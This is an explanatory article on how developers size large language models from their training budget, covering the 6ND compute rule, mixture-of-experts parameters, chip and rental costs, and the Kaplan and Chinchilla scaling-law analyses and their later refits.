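# How frontier AI models are sized from available chips and money

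## What does it mean to size a model from the resources at hand?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts what comes next in a text. These models power modern chatbots and coding assistants, and the most capable ones at any given time are called frontier models. Developers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Published counts run from a few billion to more than a trillion.

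The developer has to choose the number of parameters before training begins, and a wrong choice is expensive. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind point out that developers can typically train a model of the largest kind only once. Developers mostly work backward from the chips they have, the weeks they can spare and the money they can raise to a model that makes good use of them, rather than relying on a theory of how many parameters a given ability requires.

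### Tokens, loss and FLOP

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an average of 3.94 characters per token for English text, with a vocabulary of 128,000 distinct tokens. In the main stage of training, called pre-training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability the model assigns to the correct token. A later stage, post-training, tunes the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding. By convention, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeats, so two passes through a trillion-token collection make D two trillion.

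Loss is the average error of a model's predictions. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower loss is better, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% on the right token. Loss cannot fall to zero because no model could predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a minimum of 1.69 by fitting a formula to their own training runs.

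A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, an addition or a multiplication, on numbers such as 3.14. Pre-training the largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The training budget, C, is the total FLOP that a developer can use on one run. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction. The research organisation Epoch AI, which keeps a database of AI models, counts that instruction as two FLOP to match the way chip makers usually state speeds, according to its *Estimation* page. Some authors count it as one, so their totals for the same run are half as large.

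### Why training costs about 6 FLOP per parameter per token

A model layer with three inputs and two outputs has six parameters, one for each pair of input and output. To compute the outputs, the chip multiplies each parameter by its input and adds the product to a running total. Because each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition, computing a prediction, which engineers call the forward pass, takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

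Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. At each layer, the chip calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, which gives the direction of the adjustment. It also calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in the layer's inputs, which the layer below needs for its own adjustment. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, so the backward pass takes about 4 FLOP per parameter. Changing the parameters adds almost no arithmetic, because it happens only once per batch of tokens (16 million in the main Llama 3 run).

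Two and four make six, and over a whole run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI study that brought scaling laws to wide attention, used this estimate. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from parameters, tokens or training budget. For the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the estimate gives 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in line with Meta's figure.

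The 6ND rule leaves out the work a language model's attention mechanism does to compare each token with earlier ones. That work grows with the length of the text in view, even though the parameter count stays the same. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, it would add about 4% for the largest Llama 3 model at the 8,192-token length of its main training stage, and about two thirds at the 131,072-token length Meta used in a later stage. Papers also differ on what to count in N. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues include them. The discrepancies are usually small. Hoffmann and colleagues compared a full operation count with 6ND for six models of up to 6.8 billion parameters and found ratios between 0.99 and 1.10. That is accurate enough for choosing a model's size, because the other uncertainties are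 much larger.

### Active and total parameters

So far we have assumed that every parameter takes part in processing every token. Models that work this way, such as the largest Llama 3 model, are called dense. Many recent models instead use a mixture of experts, in which some layers consist of many parallel blocks, the experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. The developer then has two sizes to report, the active parameters, which take part in processing one token, and the total parameters, which the hardware must store. Sparsity is the ratio of total to active parameters.

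According to the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion total parameters but only 32.6 billion active ones, a sparsity of about 32. Its router picks 8 of 384 experts, or one in 48. Overall sparsity is lower than 48 because other parts of the model run for every token. Some researchers instead express sparsity as the fraction of parameters that are inactive, which for Kimi K2 would be 0.97.

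The N in 6ND counts only active parameters, since an expert that isn't used for a token does no arithmetic for it. The model card for *Trinity-Large-Preview*, from the small American developer Arcee AI, lists 398 billion total parameters, about 13 billion active parameters and more than 17 trillion training tokens. The model is close to the largest Llama 3 model in total size and training data, but 6ND puts its training compute at roughly 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about one twenty-ninth of the Llama model's.

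The table applies the rule to both, and to three older dense models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6ND, in FLOP | Source of the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | Hoffmann and colleagues |
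| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Trinity Large | 398 billion | about 13 billion | over 17 trillion | about 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Arcee AI |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to what a developer spent. Chinchilla has the fewest total parameters of the five models, but its training took more arithmetic than GPT-3's or Gopher's.

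### Designing from the load, designing from the steel

An engineer designing a bridge starts from the load. Traffic, wind and span determine the forces on each member, and these determine how strong it must be and how much steel to order. If the client cannot afford that much steel, the engineer does not make the bridge thinner to fit the budget.

A model developer in the same position does train the smaller model. Hoffmann and colleagues describe the compute budget as "often known in advance" from the number of chips available and the time the developer wants to use them. They then look for the number of parameters N and training tokens D that minimize the loss when the run uses exactly C FLOP. They don't require the model to have any particular ability or reach a particular loss.

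A developer who sized a model the way an engineer sizes a bridge would start from a required ability rather than from the available resources, and choose the N and D that achieve it with the fewest FLOPs. This requires a formula that relates size and data to the ability, as structural engineering relates a beam's thickness to the load it can bear. Scaling laws relate size and data to loss, so a developer could pick a target loss and solve for a size. But this is useful only if the developer knows what loss the ability requires.

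The two directions are less separate in practice than in theory, because companies also choose their budgets. They buy larger clusters partly because scaling laws lead them to expect better models. That expectation gives them a reason to spend more, but it doesn't establish how much spending would be enough.

### The recipe in outline

Working backward from resources, a developer goes through roughly these steps:

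1. Fix the cluster of chips and the length of the run.
2. Multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, by the running time and by utilisation (the share of peak speed that the run achieves) to get the budget C.
3. Train many small models on much smaller budgets, varying their size, and fit a scaling law to the results.
4. Extend the law to C and read off the number of parameters and tokens.
5. Train that model, once.

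The small experiments are necessary because the budget fixes only the product of N and D. With 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Meta could have trained 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, a model a tenth of that size on ten times the data, or a model ten times larger on a tenth of the data. The experiments show which split should give the lowest loss, and researchers call the parameter count in that split the compute-optimal size. A common rule of thumb for the split is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget; it does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards.

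*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the procedure in unusual detail. Meta trained on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Its small experiments used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP each, on models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters. Extending the fitted law to a budget 3,800 times larger than the biggest experiment gave an estimated optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta chose 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. It could depart slightly from the estimate because, at large budgets, the loss curve is nearly flat around its lowest point.

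*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026), a paper from Amazon's AGI group, calls scaling laws the "standard recipe" for turning a fixed budget into a model size and a token count. It also shows where the outline is too simple. Utilisation depends on the model's design, so the same chips deliver a different number of useful FLOP to different models, and step 2 cannot be finished before step 4. In the paper's example of four servers running for five days, the design that looked best on a fixed FLOP budget needed more FLOP than the cluster could deliver with that design. When the paper accounted for this limit, a less sparse model had the lower predicted loss.

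The number of chips and the time available can each limit a training run. A run can use fewer chips for longer and reach the same total compute, but only if the developer can wait, and *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) expects both limits to apply in most settings. Both limits depend on money. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that Arcee AI trained Trinity Large in 33 days for about $20 million, when the company's total capital was just under $50 million. A firm in that position has a hard limit on C, whatever model size it would prefer.

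### Enough for what?

Whether a model is large enough depends on what someone needs it to do. In Meta's 2024 tests, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 96.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 51.1% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Someone could reasonably have called the model large enough for school arithmetic, but not for answering the science questions reliably.

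The training method also affects how well a model of a given size performs. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters with Adam and AdamW, two versions of the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and AdamW gave better results at both sizes. A model that is too small to reach a performance target with one method may therefore reach it with a better one.

Training data can matter more than model size. Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its training tokens, beat Gopher across a wide range of tests on about the same budget. Chinchilla's developers also switched from the Adam optimizer to AdamW, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of data, but it does show that Gopher's results did not require 280 billion parameters. In a narrower experiment with Llama 3, Meta added the training problems from two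 mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, to the last phase of pre-training. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 24% higher on separate GSM8K problems, while the change made a negligible difference to the 405-billion-parameter model.

A sufficient size is one at which a model reaches a stated ability, given a stated method and a stated supply of data. A developer can follow the backward recipe correctly and arrive at a parameter count without ever saying what the model must be able to do. When a company announces a model with a trillion parameters, the number reflects what its chips, time and money allowed. This leaves open whether a trillion parameters are enough for what the company hopes the model will do.

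## How do chips and money become a training budget?

Four quantities determine the training budget C:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds of training

Peak speed is the most arithmetic a chip can do per second, according to its maker.

Meta's largest Llama 3 run, for example, used 16,384 H100 chips, according to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, so the cluster's peak is 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. If utilisation is 40%, the cluster delivers about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that rate, the run's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 5.9 million seconds, or 68 days. Breakdowns and restarts add to the calendar time.

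### Larger clusters and shorter numbers

By late 2026 the largest site, the AI developer SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, had about ninety times the capacity of Meta's cluster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts its computing capacity at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At the same 40% utilisation, it could repeat the Llama run in 18 hours.

These figures assume 16-bit numbers. Shorter numbers need less circuitry to multiply and less memory to store, so a chip can process more of them per second. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives the H100 a theoretical peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 8 bits, twice its 16-bit speed. Training still takes 6ND operations, but the cluster finishes them sooner.

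| Cluster | Number length | FLOP per second at 40% utilisation | Time for 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Budget for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 H100s | 16-bit | 6.5 × 10¹⁸ | 68 days | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 16,384 H100s | 8-bit | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 34 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 1.5 million H100-equivalents | 16-bit | 5.9 × 10²⁰ | 18 hours | 4.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 1.5 million H100-equivalents | 8-bit | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 9 hours | 9.3 × 10²⁷ |

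The 8-bit rows are optimistic because shorter numbers have larger rounding errors, so developers usually keep the most sensitive calculations at 16 bits or more. If 80% of the work runs at double speed and the rest at the original speed, the run takes 60% of the original time, which makes it 1.67 times as fast.

### From FLOP to dollars

A developer that rents its chips pays by the chip-hour. Dividing the compute budget by the compute one chip delivers in an hour gives the number of chip-hours, and multiplying that by the rental price gives the cost. Denain and Wu (2026) use this method in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, with a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At those prices, the Llama run would cost $40 million to $80 million, since it takes about 27 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation.

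Utilisation affects the bill as much as price does. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of only 15% to 35% for pre-training on the H800, a chip with the H100's peak speed but slower memory and slower links to other chips. At 20%, the Llama run would cost twice as much.

For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI based its estimate on the chips and training dates because it had better evidence about them than about the FLOP. It estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days, at the same range of prices. The geometric means of these ranges give roughly 185 million chip-hours and $390 million.

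Buying the chips costs far more upfront than renting them. An overview listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each. At an illustrative $30,000 each, Meta's 16,384 chips would cost about $490 million, excluding networking, buildings and electricity. That is six to twelve times the rental bill for the one run. Spread over four years of constant use, $30,000 comes to about 86 cents an hour per chip. Buying can therefore be cheaper for a company that keeps its chips busy for years, though the company also bears the loss in value as they age. Epoch AI finds that the computing performance a dollar buys has risen by 49% a year since 2023.

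OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies, and the price depends on how long they commit. Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show that it bought $5 billion of capacity through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multiyear ones. *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that Anthropic named the short-term commitments as a main cause of its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026.

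### Power, chips and lead times

A company can have the money for a larger cluster and still have to wait for it. Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so the cluster a developer can use for a training run depends largely on decisions it or its cloud provider made well beforehand.

Electricity is one constraint, although better chips need less of it for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's fleet at about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Over the same two years, the fleet's estimated capacity grew from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The power needed per H100-equivalent therefore fell from nearly 2 kilowatts to about 1.1.

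Larger projects also take longer to deliver. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. On that assumption, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as simple extrapolation suggests. The delay applies mainly to a company's total stock of chips, because the company can still enlarge a single training run by giving it a bigger share of that stock.

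Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, while the total computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. If both rates held, the largest training run's share of new supply would double every year, which can't continue indefinitely.

Financing looked less pressing in 2026, when Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* concluded from Anthropic's expansion that money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's later filing put its compute commitments at nearly $900 billion, extending to 2045. Such commitments depend on investors staying confident, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons growth might slow, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

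### Why a run can be too long

A developer short of chips can train for longer on the ones it has. After some months, continuing the run becomes a poor use of those chips, because a rival that starts later can use better chips and methods.

Suppose that a developer has to finish by a fixed date, and that progress raises what a dollar of training achieves at a continuous rate g per year. A run of L years has to start L years before the deadline, with the chips and methods of that time. What it achieves is proportional to

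L × e^(−gL)

The first factor rises with a longer run, and the second falls with an earlier start. Their product is largest when L = 1/g. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a LessWrong post, gives a best length of 42.6 months if only hardware improves and g is 0.281.

Progress in training methods considerably shortens the best length for a run. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) concluded that runs would probably stay under 14 to 15 months. In a later update, Epoch AI assumed that better algorithms multiply the value of compute by 3 each year and that better hardware multiplies it by 1.35. Together these give a g of about 1.4 and a best length of 8.6 months. Epoch AI's range for the yearly gain from algorithms runs from 2 to 6 times. The formula gives about 12 months at the low end of that range and less than 6 months at the high end.

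The penalty for missing the best length is modest. By the same formula, a run half as long achieves 82% of the maximum and a run twice as long achieves 74%. Developers with commercial reasons to release a model early therefore lose little by stopping after four months. The formula also assumes that the developer cannot improve anything once the run has begun, but Epoch AI believes engineers can add newly acquired chips partway through.

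Training times for frontier language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. On that trend, they would reach the estimated limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers would need more chips or faster ones to keep training budgets growing at the same rate.

### Why adding chips eventually lowers utilisation

Chips in a training run have to exchange results, and these exchanges take up a larger share of the run as the cluster grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled this problem theoretically because testing it directly would take millions of chips.

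Part of the difficulty is that each chip can calculate much faster than it can fetch data. At 8 bits, an H100 can perform about 299 multiply-and-add operations in the time it needs to fetch one byte from its main memory. To keep calculating without waiting, it has to reuse each number many times, which is possible only when it multiplies large tables of numbers, roughly 900 rows by 900 columns if they are square. Splitting the same model across more chips gives each chip a smaller piece, and past a certain point the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from their own memory or from other chips over the network.

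A developer can offset this by processing more tokens in each batch, but a larger batch helps only while it makes each parameter update noticeably more accurate. Using fewer, wider layers would also help, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little good research on how this affects a model's quality.

For a three-month run with the hardware and methods of 2024, they estimate that utilisation begins to fall significantly above about 10²⁸ FLOP. Faster links between servers could raise that threshold to about 10³⁰ FLOP. The 90-day run on 1.5 million H100-equivalents in the table above would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 16-bit precision and nearly 10²⁸ at 8-bit, so the largest site of 2026 could attempt a run close to the lower threshold.

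A harder limit comes from latency, the minimum delay before a calculation or message finishes. The argument runs as follows:

1. A simplified model has L layers (here L is a number of layers), each with two multiplications in the forward pass and two steps in the backward pass. The chips have to do these in order, so each batch takes at least 4L delays.
2. With 20 training tokens per parameter and b tokens per batch, the run needs 20N/b batches.
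3. The run therefore lasts at least 80 × N × L/b delays, however many chips the developer adds.

With 100 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and a delay of 9 millionths of a second, the largest dense model that can be trained in three months has about 400 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that these are rough estimates. The limit rises with the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers, so doubling the batch quadruples it. If batches as large as Llama 3's 16 million tokens remain efficient, the limit would be sixteen times higher for the same number of layers. In their most optimistic case, it reaches 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and a run of that size would need more energy than the world uses in a year. Other simplifications make their results too generous. For example, their simulated chips never fail. Training a smaller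 model on more tokens also lowers the limit, because the run then needs more batches in sequence.

### Where the growth has come from

Epoch AI has split the growth in training compute since 2018 into its components:

| Component | Growth per year | Approximate share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 27% |

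The three rates multiply to growth of about 3.6 times a year, below the 4.2 times that Epoch AI measured directly. The product is lower because Epoch lacked some of the figures for many models. Utilisation contributed little, rising by a factor of about 1.1 a year among the 22 models with estimates.

The November 2026 dashboard shows faster overall growth, with training compute growing 5x a year since 2020 and training costs growing 3.5x a year. Longer training runs account for a factor of 1.4 in the yearly compute growth. If run length stopped growing and nothing replaced that factor, training compute would grow only about 3.6x a year.

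### One run's share of the fleet

A company can give only a small part of its fleet to one model, because it also needs chips to answer users' requests, test ideas, train other models and run reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. It uses chips inefficiently because the model spends much of the time generating text, and Denain and Wu assume utilisation of at most 20%.

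Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving users. Both figures come from press reports of documents for investors, and the $5 billion also depends on a guess about how OpenAI spread research costs over several years. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models OpenAI released. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

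Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that published accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final training runs took 12.3% of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The runs' share of the computation performed was probably higher than their share of spending, since experiments leave chips idle more often.

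The division of compute between research and serving varies by company and year. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between the two, according to Epoch AI. At most 27% of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, down from 44% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's calculation from the company's filing (*Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). At least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic says that customers want more compute than it has, so a larger training run can mean turning away paying work.

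At the end of 2025, for example, OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents, which could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed. If half of that compute goes to research and development, and a tenth of that half to one final run, the run's budget is about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This allocation is generous, because the tenth that OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024 covered several models. To finish the run within 90 days, OpenAI would have to set aside about 350,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of its fleet.

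## Once the budget is fixed, how are parameters and data chosen?

A budget of 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the rough figure for one OpenAI run at the end of 2025, could train a dense model of 3 trillion parameters on 61 trillion tokens, or one of 300 billion parameters on 610 trillion tokens. To choose between such pairs, a developer uses its small training runs to estimate how strongly the loss depends on parameters and on data.

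### A formula for the loss

Most work in this area builds on a formula from Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss at the end of pre-training, and E, A, B, α and β are positive constants that researchers estimate from experiments. E is the minimum loss, which even a perfect model would have. The second term is a penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is a penalty for training on a limited number of tokens. The exponents α and β determine how quickly each penalty shrinks. If α is 0.35, for example, doubling the parameters reduces the second term by about a fifth.

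The constants hold only for one model design, one collection of text and one training method. A developer that changes any of these has to fit the constants again.

### Deriving the best size

On a fixed budget, C = 6ND, so choosing N also determines D as C/(6N). Putting this into the formula leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the parameter penalty falls and the data penalty rises. At the lowest point of the curve the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

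α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Making the model 1% larger reduces the parameter penalty by about α% of its value. It also takes away about 1% of the tokens, which raises the data penalty by about β% of its value. At the best size, the gain and the loss are equal. Solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^a, where a = β/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β))

If the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power a, the best number of tokens grows as compute to the power 1 − a. For large runs, a is the most important number because it determines how a developer should divide extra compute between parameters and tokens. With 100 times the compute, a developer should use 10 times the parameters and 10 times the tokens if a = 0.5, but 29 times the parameters and only 3.5 times the tokens if a = 0.73.

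### The isoFLOP experiment

Researchers can also find the best size without assuming a formula for the loss. They train models of many sizes on the same number of FLOP, which is why they call the result an isoFLOP curve:

1. Choose a small budget, such as 10²⁰ FLOP.
2. Train models of several sizes, giving each one as many tokens as the budget allows.
3. Plot the final loss against the number of parameters, on a logarithmic scale.
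4. Fit a parabola to the points and read off its minimum.
5. Repeat at larger budgets and fit a power law through the minima.

The curve is U-shaped. Models on the left train on plenty of text but have too few parameters to make full use of it. Those on the right have so many parameters that the budget runs out before they have trained on enough text.

Hoffmann and colleagues did this at nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, with models of up to 16 billion parameters. The method assumes that the minima keep following a power law beyond the largest experiment. At the higher budgets, the best model size grew slightly more slowly than a power law predicts, and Hoffmann and colleagues warned that their extrapolated model sizes might still be too large.

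### Kaplan and Chinchilla

Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had reached a very different answer, writing that "big models may be more important than big data." They found that the best number of parameters grows with compute, C, as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a model more than five times as large on less than twice the data.

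Accordingly, developers trained most of the large models that followed on about 300 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. Megatron-Turing NLG, the largest dense language model when the Chinchilla study appeared, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, or about half a token per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and estimated the exponent in three ways. The isoFLOP experiment gave 0.49, choosing the model with the lowest loss at each point along many training curves gave 0.50, and fitting the loss formula directly gave 0.46. All three results implied that parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate, and that the best model for Gopher's budget had between 40 and 70 billion parameters.

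The researchers tested the prediction with Chinchilla, a model at the top of the predicted size range. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. This was a single comparison at large scale, and they had no intermediate runs to check the trend between their small models and these two.

The disagreement is much larger at later budgets. For Llama 3's budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives a model with more than 10 trillion parameters, trained on less than a trillion tokens.

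### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and the loss is lowest when the decline ends with the run. The 2020 study used the same schedule for all its models and measured losses partway through. Those losses were higher than the same models would have reached with a schedule that ended at that point, so training on less data looked worse than it was. The recent survey *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a similar explanation.

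Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that a larger cause was that the 2020 study left embeddings out of its parameter count. That study used small models, in which embeddings are a large share of the parameters. In a model with about 10 million other parameters, embeddings make up half the total. Their share shrinks as models grow, so the count without them rises faster than the full count, which makes the exponent too high.

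To check this, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla loss formula to simulate results under the conditions of the 2020 study. They got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. Changing the learning-rate schedule as the Chinchilla team had done raised the exponent only from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas that team had expected it to fall. We can't tell from models this small how schedules affect large ones, but the simulation and the experiment agree on the effect of how parameters are counted.

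Another reanalysis, by Porian and colleagues in 2024, traced the gap to how the 2020 study counted the last layer's arithmetic, handled the warm-up phase at the start of training and tuned the optimizer. None of these explanations supports using the higher exponent for large models.

### A repaired fit

The Chinchilla study also had a fault, because its third method implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods and the Chinchilla model itself pointed to about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Chinchilla Scaling* by recovering 240 data points from a published chart. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss from the dot's colour.

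They found that the published constants fitted these points badly. The stated uncertainty was also implausibly small, because a result that precise would have required about 600,000 training runs and the original team had probably done fewer than 500. One of the original study's lead authors then confirmed that the cause was the fitting program, which had averaged errors instead of adding them and had stopped before it reached the best fit. Rounding worsened the fit further, because the original paper printed 0.28 for an exponent fitted at 0.2849.

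The new fit is

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The refit gives an exponent of 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. Its data were read from a chart, with the loss accurate only to about 0.01, and some constants remain very uncertain (one is estimated at 2085, with a standard error of 1293). At Llama 3's budget, the refitted constants give a best size of about 619 billion parameters. The original constants give about 273 billion because of a fault in a curve-fitting program.

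| Study | Method | Exponent for parameters | Growth in best size for ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Small models, embeddings left out | 0.73 | 5.4 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Lowest points of training curves | 0.50 | 3.2 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | IsoFLOP curves | 0.49 | 3.1 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss formula | 0.46 | 2.9 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss formula, refitted | 0.51 | 3.2 times |
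| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | IsoFLOP curves | 0.47 | 3.0 times |

### A shortcut

If parameters and tokens grow at the same rate, their ratio stays constant. Call it r, the number of tokens per parameter. Then D = rN and C = 6rN², so

N = √(C/6r)

At 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, r = 20 tokens per parameter gives about 563 billion parameters, and r = 40 gives about 398 billion. The parameter count scales with the square root of the budget divided by r, so doubling r makes the model only 29% smaller, and doubling the model's size at the same r takes four times the budget. The table shows the shortcut's results for Chinchilla's budget, Llama 3's budget, the OpenAI example and a 90-day run on 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

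| Budget, in FLOP | Size at 20 tokens per parameter | Tokens | Size at 40 tokens per parameter | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 50 billion | 2.0 trillion |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 563 billion | 11 trillion | 398 billion | 16 trillion |
| 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 3.0 trillion | 61 trillion | 2.1 trillion | 86 trillion |
| 4.6 × 10²⁷ | 6.2 trillion | 124 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 175 trillion |

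These sizes are for dense models and don't account for the cost of running the model. A developer with many users may train a smaller model for longer to reduce that cost.

### How Meta arrived at 405 billion

Meta fitted its own law for Llama 3 instead of borrowing the ratio of 20. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, its researchers drew isoFLOP curves on the company's own mix of text and found the minimum of each. They then fitted a power law to the number of training tokens at those minima:

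best number of tokens = 0.29 × C^0.53

"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" writes the optimal number of training tokens for a compute budget C as N*(C), which readers can easily mistake for model size because N usually means parameters. Dividing the budget by six times the number of tokens gives the number of parameters, which grows as the budget to the power 0.47. Tokens grow slightly faster, with an exponent of 0.53. Meta's estimated optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens is about 41 tokens per parameter.

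Readers can't reproduce the token count from the printed constants, which give about 10.5 trillion. Rounding explains part of the gap. Changing the exponent by 0.005 shifts the token count by a third at this budget, and constants that round to the printed ones can give up to about 14.3 trillion.

The extrapolation adds uncertainty too. Over a 3,800-fold increase in budget, an error of 0.02 in the exponent changes the recommended size by about 18%, and an error of 0.05 changes it by about 50%.

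### What a wrong size costs

Meta could depart slightly from its estimate because the loss curve is nearly flat around its minimum. Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted formula shows how flat the curve is at Llama 3's budget. The last column gives the share of the budget that a model of the best size would need to reach the same loss.

| Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss above the minimum E | Equivalent budget at the best size |
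|---|---|---|---|
| 155 billion | 41 trillion | 0.084 | 52% |
| 309 billion | 20 trillion | 0.077 | 84% |
| 619 billion | 10 trillion | 0.075 | 100% |
| 1.2 trillion | 5 trillion | 0.077 | 84% |
| 2.5 trillion | 2.6 trillion | 0.084 | 51% |

Training a model at half or twice the best size wastes about a sixth of the budget, though it raises the loss by only about 0.002. Training one at a quarter or four times the best size wastes nearly half the budget. Meta's 405-billion-parameter model would waste only about 6% even if this formula, rather than Meta's own, were right for Meta's data.

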